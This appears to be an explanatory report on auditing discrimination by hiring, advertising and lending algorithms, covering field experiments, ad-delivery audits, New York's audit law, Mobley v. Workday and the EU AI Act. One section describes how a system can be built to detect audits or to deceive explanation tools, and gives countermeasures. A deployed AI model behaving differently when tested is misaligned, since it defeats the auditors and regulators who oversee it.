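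The experiment can't show whether a person or a program turned an applicant down. The racial gap varied little between the outside companies that run employers' hiring websites, which suggests that screening software does not explain why some firms discriminated more than others. Where an employer required a personality test, the researchers submitted answers that would pass, and would therefore have missed any bias in a test like the pymetrics games. They also measured only the first contact, so they could not detect discrimination in interviews or pay.

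A more basic limitation is that the paired CVs are equally good by design. Suppose a program ignores names and rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year. It will treat Emily and Lakisha identically, so a correspondence experiment will find nothing, even if the rule excludes twice as many women as men. The design is therefore good at detecting disparate treatment but can miss disparate impact entirely. The Rotterdam test that changed everyone's recorded sex has the same limitation.

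### Whether names signal race or class

An employer who ignores a CV with the name Lakisha may be reacting to the applicant's race, or to a guess that she grew up poor. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the second explanation using mothers' education in Massachusetts birth records. Among Black girls named Aisha, 77% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 56% of those named Latoya. Yet employers called back only 2.2% of CVs with the name Aisha, compared with 8.4% for Latoya. Within each race and sex, names with better-educated mothers got no more callbacks. This is a weak test, because each female name appeared on only about 200 CVs and each male name on about 70.

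It also relies on families' actual backgrounds, which employers don't know. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, instead asked 11,530 people in five surveys what they inferred from 1,000 names. Respondents thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. When one survey stated the person's education, as a CV does, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class. The difference was much smaller if the person had a degree from an Ivy League university.

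A researcher who avoids names associated with poverty may also weaken the signal of race. Gaddis (2017) found that names more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, were less likely to be recognised as Black than names like DaShawn and Tanisha.

Other evidence supports the usual reading. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each race and sex and found no detectable difference in contact rates among the names within each group. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola tested this reading with many aliases and public records, and defended the use of such names.

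The objection has more bearing on how far the results generalise than on whether discrimination occurred. An employer who assumes that applicants are poor because they are Black is still using a racial stereotype, which the law treats as disparate treatment. But if the chosen names suggest a poorer background than most Black applicants' names do, the experiments overstate the penalty a typical Black applicant faces.

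### Who gets to see an advert

Discrimination can begin before anyone applies for a job, if an online platform shows the advert mostly to one group. Auditors can study this using automated accounts that differ only in a stated trait. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which Google accounts registered as female saw fewer adverts related to high-paying jobs than accounts registered as male. The experiment could not show why. Google's software might have favoured men, or other advertisers might have outbid the employers for women's attention. Test accounts also take a lot of work to create, and most platforms prohibit them.

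For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues placed their own adverts on Facebook instead. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and Facebook decides which members of that audience see the advert by holding an auction each time it has a space to fill. The winner depends on the bid and on Facebook's predictions of how people will respond to the advert and how relevant this user will find it.

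The researchers spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts. Whenever they compared adverts with different content, they ran them at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so targeting could not explain differences in who saw them. Adverts for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

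Facebook reports the sex of the people who see an advert but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which state each voter's race. They uploaded a list of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. When Facebook reported that someone in Charlotte had seen the advert, for example, they could infer that the person was Black. They also made a second list with the regions swapped, to check whether an apparent effect of race was really an effect of location.

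Part of the skew came from the advertising market. When the researchers changed only the budget, the adverts with the smallest budget reached an audience that was more than 55% male, while those with the largest reached one that was less than 45% male. This fits the theory that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with little money loses more of the auctions to show them adverts.

Facebook's own predictions also affected who saw the adverts. The researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so people saw only a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the adverts to different audiences. Users could not see any difference, so Facebook's software had most likely classified the images and predicted whom they would interest.

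Facebook could reply that men are more likely to have experience in the lumber industry. Imana and colleagues therefore compared jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If a platform considered only qualifications, adverts for the two jobs should reach the same mix of men and women. The researchers ran both adverts at the same time for the same audience, and did the same with pairs of jobs in software engineering and sales.

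On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart advert, a difference that qualifications could not explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. That makes it harder to argue that skewed delivery is unavoidable, although an experiment with a few adverts could miss a small effect. Women may have been less interested in the Domino's job, but Imana and colleagues argue that predicted interest isn't a qualification, so it may not legally justify the skew. It is less clear whether the platform or the advertiser is responsible when the advertiser has asked for the people most likely to respond.

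Employers can add to the problem through the pictures they choose. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) showed from Facebook's public library of adverts that some employers ran many campaigns picturing people of only one gender. Facebook's delivery system can then amplify that choice.

The US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2022 over housing adverts. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, Meta's system disproportionately showed Black users adverts for homes in mostly Black ZIP codes, and white users adverts for homes in mostly white ones. In the settlement, Meta agreed to add a second algorithm, called the Variance Reduction System, which leaves the original delivery algorithm in place and adjusts delivery until the people who see an advert better represent everyone eligible to see it. If 30% of eligible users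 are Black but 60% of those who have seen the advert so far are, the new algorithm steers later showings towards other users. Nobody has to establish which input caused the skew, so the remedy suits a system that outsiders can test but not inspect.

### Records and models

Researchers used decision records for many of the cases in earlier sections, including COMPAS, pymetrics and the personal loans. Records show what happened to real people, including the effects of rules that a correspondence experiment would miss. If the records include later events, such as repayments, an auditor can also run an outcome test. But the records leave out anyone who never saw the advert. The auditor also has to adjust for differences between applicants, whereas an experiment starts with matched applicants.

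An auditor with access to the model can change one input at a time, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, or read the code, as the pymetrics auditors did. This is the most direct way to learn how a model uses an input, but it can't show whether caseworkers follow the scores or whether applicants resemble the people in the test data.

### Following applicants through Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between September 2017 and September 2022.

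An employer sends a vacancy to the agency, which assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms and enters them into TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. TalentClue returns a list of matching profiles, from which the analyst draws up a shortlist. The employer then interviews candidates and makes the final decision.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit that compared only registration and hiring would have missed the gender disparity in the shortlists.

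| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for better-paid and full-time ones. The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors. The gap between women and men in shortlisting was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55, with the agency shortlisting 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. It shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates and 5.8% of other EU citizens, though the audit could not adjust for language skills or foreign qualifications.

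Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with official labour statistics and found that nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. People in this group may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The usual comparison of selection rates could not have revealed their absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

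The audit could find disparities but not explain them. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did so. The agency also kept no record of search terms or of reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist, and it had no access to the platform's matching rules. The data did not include skills or experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. Even the finding that men and women were hired at similar rates is uncertain, because the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions.

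The result of an audit would also have depended on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate fell from about 18% to 9% in the same period, which would have narrowed the gap even if the ratio of women's rate to men's had stayed the same. But these figures imply that the ratio also rose, from roughly 70% to at least 87%, for reasons the audit does not identify.

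### Passing an audit without being fair

A company can get a good audit result by choosing which people to count. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job. A basic filter lets through 160 men and 100 women, and a model then recommends half of each group. An audit of the model alone finds an impact ratio of 1.0. Across the whole process, 40% of men and 25% of women are recommended, a ratio of 0.63. Pooling different positions can also hide a disparity.

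An audit's result can also depend on the choice of measure. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automated the correspondence experiment to test a model that matches CVs to jobs. They used language models to write 100 basic CVs and then add signals of traits such as age, sex or disability. They calculated nine measures of fairness and ranking quality. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within their limits, but changes in rank and a measure of ranking quality produced borderline warnings. One warning concerned the neutral CVs, so not every warning was a sign of bias. They recommend reporting results under both a strict research threshold and a relaxed one for executives and lawyers. Reporting both is transparent, but a company that published only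 the relaxed version could report a pass where the strict threshold gives a warning.

A company can also deliberately make its system behave differently during an audit. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A lender could give an auditor a copy of its model altered to appear fairer, or program the real one to recognise test applications. Matched pairs are easy to spot if they arrive together and differ only in a name, which is one reason Kline and colleagues spread their applications over several days.

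Explanations can also mislead. Some tools explain a model's decision by making many small changes to a person's record and seeing how the score changes. Many of the altered records are unrealistic, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that used race for realistic records and a harmless rule for unrealistic ones, and two popular explanation tools often failed to reveal the use of race.

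A company can also explain its decisions with a simple rule that fits most of them but leaves out the discriminatory ones. Suppose a lender refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants and says that it refuses people whose debts exceed half their income. The rule accounts for 60 of the refusals and correctly predicts every approval, so it matches 96% of decisions. But if the other 40 refusals all went to members of one minority, the rule conceals the discrimination. In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called this practice fairwashing and showed that a program can search for such rules.

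An organisation may also give a false account, as the Dutch tax authority did when it denied using nationality to select parents for extra checks.

### Making audits harder to game

Many proposals would give auditors more access. Galdón-Clavell cites work by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires access to the model's internal workings and to information about how the company developed and uses it, as well as the ability to send inputs and observe outputs. An auditor who can read the code is more likely to find a rule that changes the system's behavior during tests. An auditor who can see how the system was developed and is used is more likely to notice if the company has omitted the stage where a group drops out.

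More access usually requires the company's cooperation, which gives it a chance to prepare. Imana and colleagues prefer methods that need only what an ordinary advertiser can see, so that the public does not have to rely on regulators or on platforms policing themselves. Auditors can also compare results from the two approaches. If a model treats paired applications equally in the company's test environment but not when they arrive through its public website, the auditor knows that the two setups differ in some way.

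Auditors can also check whether they have been given the model the company uses. They can, for example, take a random sample of real decisions, run the same inputs through the audited copy and compare the results with the recorded scores. A mismatch would show that the company had supplied a different version or changed the scores afterwards. The check works only if the company keeps complete records and the auditor, not the company, chooses the sample.

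Auditors can limit their freedom to pick convenient measures by publishing their plan before they see any results, as Kline and colleagues did. The plan would specify the groups, the stages of the process, the measures and the thresholds. To check an explanation, an auditor can test the stated rule on every decision and see whether the exceptions fall mainly on one group. In the lending example, this test would reveal the 40 unexplained refusals, even though the rule is right 96% of the time.

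Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas conducts audits, recommends continuous monitoring between independent audits. Organisations would record search terms, filters and human decisions, and investigate when a disparity crosses a set threshold. With such records, Barcelona Activa could have found out whether its analysts were filtering candidates by sex or age. She also recommends that public agencies demand access to documentation and test results before they buy a system.

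## Audit duties, lawsuits and the dispute over disparate impact

In most of the audits described so far, the company agreed to be audited or outsiders did the audit without its help. New York City, however, requires employers that use certain hiring tools to have them audited.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 5, 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates. An employer may not use such a tool in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

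The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out the calculation. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool only scores candidates, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead, which is the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

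The scoring rate can miss a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.49 / 0.51, or 0.96. But if recruiters interview only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

The law has no pass mark. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer does not have to take any particular action after a poor result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to examine the algorithm and interpret the evidence, and that an audit may leave out some historical data, such as certain periods, if it discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected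 audits done under the law and built software to automate them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they also found problems with the quality of the data and the groups the audits cover.

The larger gap is in the definition of a covered tool, which includes only tools whose output replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Under the city's rule, the output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or override other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read CVs alongside the scores can therefore decide that the law does not apply, and does not have to tell anyone.

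In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have had no duty to publish because they used no covered tool, but an outsider could not tell which. Employers also have a reason to withhold a bad audit, because a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. The published audits may therefore look better than a full set would.

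In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reported on the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. The comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants who do not know a tool was used cannot complain about it. The city has committed to adopting most of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

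### Mobley v. Workday: whether a vendor can be liable

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies. A lawsuit in California is about whether the company that makes the software can be liable too.

Workday runs the online application systems of thousands of organisations and sells them tools that compare applicants with vacancies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and that employers turned him down every time. Once, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and that some employers' assessments, including pymetrics games, disadvantaged people with his conditions.

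Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint but let the plaintiff amend it. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) allowed much of the amended complaint to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they state a plausible claim.

Workday argued that federal employment law does not cover software vendors. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting candidates. By contrast, she reasoned, a spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. Workday allegedly does take part, because its tools recommend some applicants and reject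 others.

Lin also considered a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers using the tool would have to know about the design before anyone could sue them for intentional discrimination. If the employers did not know and the vendor were not liable, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had given no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers. She allowed the disparate impact claims over race, age and disability to proceed.

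Lin thought that 100 rejections, some of them in the middle of the night, made those claims plausible. The rejections are much weaker as evidence of a disparity. Some applicants to employers that used pymetrics also failed everywhere they applied, whatever their race, and one man's record does not show how younger or white applicants did on the same platform.

### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite others to join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed the result to the employer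 or rejected them automatically.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job advert and the application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said these ratings were not recommendations. Lin replied that someone with a "low" rating could qualify for the collective, but left the parties to work out the cutoff.

Workday also objected that employers choose which features to switch on, and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin thought these differences could be considered later, because everyone in the collective shared the question of whether Workday's AI had a disparate impact on people over 40. The company warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might be eligible. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis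 for denying notice".

The order set a low standard of proof, similar to the one for dismissing a complaint, and its only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify possible members. Lin did not find that the software had disadvantaged anyone.

The age claim also depends on a legal question that data cannot settle. The federal age discrimination law clearly protects employees from practices with a disparate impact, but courts disagree about whether it also protects applicants. Lin ruled in March 2026 that applicants can bring such claims, as HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had ruled that they cannot. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so a higher court could still end the age claim after years of litigation.

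### Who has the data

The plaintiffs need each applicant's group and result to compare selection rates. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes two rulings of May 29, 2026 that made this harder.

The plaintiffs asked for the data from Workday's bias tests of its tools, but a magistrate judge refused. She or he held that the data and results were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the testing in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not waive the protection, so the company can keep telling the public that it tests its products rigorously without showing the plaintiffs the results.

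The plaintiffs also asked for the applicant data that Workday holds for its customers. The judge ruled that Workday did not control this data in the legal sense, because the company had no right to obtain it on demand. Some employers that had received demands for the same data had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

The first ruling may also affect how companies run audits. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that the results stay confidential. That may make companies more willing to look for problems, since a bad result is less likely to be used against them. But it also makes the results harder to obtain in lawsuits, where a court could test them.

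### California law and the fight over class treatment

On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs say Workday designed, maintained and ran the tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Lin held that Workday can be liable under state law for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs do not first have to prove that its customers broke the law.

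Lin also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and is a cancer survivor, pursue a claim about proxies for disability. The plaintiff alleges that hiring algorithms can screen people out because of medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Workday called the lawsuit's claims false and said that its technology considers only job qualifications, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A tool can ignore protected traits and still use proxies for them, as the earlier cases show.

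The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026 Workday opposed this and separately asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings.

Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It says that the three disputed features came from two companies, were trained on different data and work differently for each customer, and that recruiters make the decisions. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. The expert also gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

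The pymetrics study partly supports Workday's argument about differences between employers, because its results varied so much by position that a single average could be misleading. But each pymetrics client had its own model. If Candidate Skills Match applies the same method to every vacancy, a combined analysis makes more sense, as long as it adjusts for the jobs people applied for.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes the rejections alone weaker evidence that the features discriminate, but it does not show that the features are fair, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections from both kinds of employer. A proper comparison would need the results of all applicants.

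Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, the people in the age collective would have to sue one by one, and few could afford to hire experts. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Earnest: a settlement over student loans

Settlements are quicker than trials, but they rarely establish the facts. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that it had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. One input was the default rate of former students at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

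Suppose two nurses have the same income, debts and payment history, but 15% of borrowers from one nurse's college default, compared with 3% from the other's. A model that uses the college's default rate will score the first nurse as riskier because of what other students did. The rate might predict default even among otherwise similar borrowers of the same race, in which case it would not be purely a proxy for race. The settlement did not resolve this, because Earnest admitted no wrongdoing and no court examined the model.

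The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair disparities, assess their risks and keep written records of both. Earnest's duties continue after a test finds a problem, whereas Local Law 144 requires employers to publish an audit but not to act on it.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Massachusetts case came as the federal government was abandoning the doctrine behind it. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and review pending ones, and directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state versions of the doctrine.

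The EEOC supported Mobley's case against Workday in 2024. In September 2025 it moved to close the complaints it was still investigating that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went furthest in lending, with the rule that took effect in July 2026. The bureau argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination against applicants but lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it recognised disparate impact under other statutes. Critics reply that Congress passed the credit law soon after *Griggs*, that congressional reports at the time referred to that decision, and that regulators had read the law to cover disparate impact for almost 50 years. Courts could disagree with the bureau, since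 they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mortgage applicants can also rely on the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in 2015.

Employment law, the subject of a federal memo in June 2026, is harder to change by executive action because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Even if an agency stops bringing cases and rewrites its guidance, people like Mobley can still sue, but without an investigator who can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins.

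### The arguments for and against the doctrine

The government's constitutional argument starts from the rule that the state may almost never treat people differently because of their race. If the state cannot aim for a racial balance itself, the argument goes, it should not be able to push private companies to do so. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in *Ricci*, writing that disparate impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales". A law can create this pressure without mentioning quotas, because a company whose figures look bad faces an expensive lawsuit even if it would eventually win. The safe course is to adjust its practices until the figures look better. New Haven discarded its firefighters' exam for much the same reason. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions strengthened the argument.

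The argument from merit concerns individuals. Groups of applicants differ in schooling and experience, mostly for reasons the employer did not cause. If a test predicts who will do the job well, an applicant who passes has earned the result. Employers that fear liability may replace such a test with vaguer judgements, which can harm capable applicants from every group and leave more room for prejudice.

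Defenders of disparate impact reply that the law targets only disparities that an employer cannot justify or could easily avoid. They argue that a requirement that does not predict performance does not measure merit, and that dropping it for everyone does not classify anyone by race. Comparing groups can also expose a poor measure, as it did with the hospital algorithm that ranked patients by cost.

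Defenders of disparate-impact liability argue that a ban on intentional discrimination alone would miss most algorithmic cases. Nobody at Amazon is known to have programmed its recruiting model to penalize résumés containing the word "women's". If a model picks up a harmful pattern on its own, there may be no intent to prove. Someone who does intend to discriminate can also use a neutral-looking model to hide it.

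The constitutional objection is strongest when a developer chooses a model because its racial gap is smallest, and weak when an audit leads a company to remove an input that predicts nothing. The merit argument depends on evidence that a tool predicts performance. The pymetrics study lacked that evidence, and the evidence for Rotterdam's welfare model was weak. Requiring a company to produce such evidence serves both merit and equality.

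### State laws

Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover automated tools in employment, housing and lending. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

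Colorado has retreated from its 2024 law, which would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and users to assess each system's effects. The legislature delayed the law from February to June 2026 after companies objected to the cost. A second executive order, in December 2025, criticised the law by name and suggested that it could force AI models to produce false results.

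Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new version, due to apply from January 1, 2027, focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and letting people correct their data or ask for human review. These rights may help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they are less useful against a disparity that appears only across thousands of decisions.

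### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats most systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high risk, though it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. It places most of the duties on the provider, usually the company that develops the system.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must identify its risks, examine the training data for likely biases and take steps to reduce them. The provider must also document how the system works, build in record-keeping and human oversight, and test its accuracy. Providers of hiring and credit systems can generally check their own compliance without an outside auditor. After the sale, the provider of any high-risk system must monitor how it performs.

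An employer or lender that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell the people it affects. Lenders must also assess a credit-scoring system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. Someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

The Act requires much more preparation than Local Law 144, but it does not set a measure of fairness or require companies to publish selection rates. A regulator can demand the documents, but a rejected applicant would still struggle to learn how the system treated other people. The logs could help fill gaps like those in the records of Barcelona's employment agency.

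These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. Until December 2027, applicants have to rely on the EU's existing laws on discrimination and data protection. After that, a system that a private company already has on the market will be exempt from most of the new duties unless its design changes significantly.

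## How complete the record is, and how human decisions compare

Courts and regulators have ruled on few of the well-known cases of discrimination by predictive systems. Most of the evidence comes from researchers, journalists and people who are suing, and it varies greatly in strength.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding by a court or regulator | The Dutch benefits office's use of nationality | That an organisation broke the law | Covers one system under one country's law |
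| Independent measurement of real decisions | ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS | How results differed among real people | Analysts may disagree about which measure matters |
| Experiment from outside | Job adverts placed on Facebook | That the platform itself produced a difference | Covers only the adverts tested |
| Simulation | PredPol's algorithm run on Oakland's drug records | What a system would do with certain data | Nobody acted on the results |
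| Journalism based on unnamed sources | Amazon's recruiting tool | That insiders described a problem | Outsiders can't check it or measure its size |
| Unproven allegation | *Mobley v. Workday* | That a claim is plausible enough to proceed | No court has decided the facts |
| Inquiry that found no violation | The Apple Card | That a particular test found nothing unlawful | The test may miss other kinds of unfairness |

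The first six rows are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest, but a legal finding isn't always more informative than a measurement. The Dutch regulator could demand internal documents and settle a legal question. ProPublica had no such powers, but it published figures on thousands of defendants that other researchers could check and dispute. A settlement that leaves the facts unresolved, such as Earnest's, belongs with the unproven allegations.

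A finding of no violation is only as reliable as the test behind it. The Apple Card report found no violation, but it did not cover how men and women repaid.

### Which countries, sectors and groups auditors study

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 academic audits of online platforms such as search engines and social media. The United States featured in 100 of them, and Germany, the next most common country, in 24. Three quarters of the audits used English-language content, and none focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. Google Search appeared in 67 of the audits.

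Only 46 of the audits examined a group trait. Of these, 38 covered gender, 17 race, 17 age, three religion and three sexuality. None covered disability. Most of the gender studies used only two categories, and most of the race studies used only American data.

The review leaves out systems that the public cannot use directly, such as credit models and employers' internal tools. Researchers almost anywhere can test a public system like Google Search, so unequal access does not explain why they mostly test it in America.

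Systems that outsiders can't access have had even less scrutiny in poorer countries. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments published over ten years on systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. In India, three academic teams adapted the Gender Shades method to commercial face and speech software and found that the software performed much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. Amnesty International tried to audit a government system in the state of Telangana but was refused access.

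Some completed audits also remain secret. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind this count, examined a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risks, and concluded that the model mostly detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it was never released. Eticas has an interest in more auditing, and a different definition of an audit would change the count somewhat, but neither explains a gap as large as the one between fewer than 20 audits and hundreds of known systems.

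Access to data also affects which sectors are audited. ProPublica could study COMPAS because Florida's records are public, and the vendor pymetrics agreed to give researchers access to its data. Most lenders keep their tests confidential. Disability is poorly covered even where audits are compulsory. New York City requires audits of hiring tools, for example, but auditors do not have to examine disability.

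### What incident databases contain

Incident databases collect reports of harm from all kinds of AI systems, mostly from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and that an automated monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held 9,218. The AI Incident Database accepts "alleged" harm, so an entry may describe harm that no one has proved.

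A case reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that an AI system was involved, keeps a record and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

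Discrimination by predictive systems is especially easy to miss this way. A reporter can describe a car crash, but a gap in loan approvals appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. In an earlier count of deployers in the AI Incident Database, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla had the most incidents, with 39, followed by Facebook with 36. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

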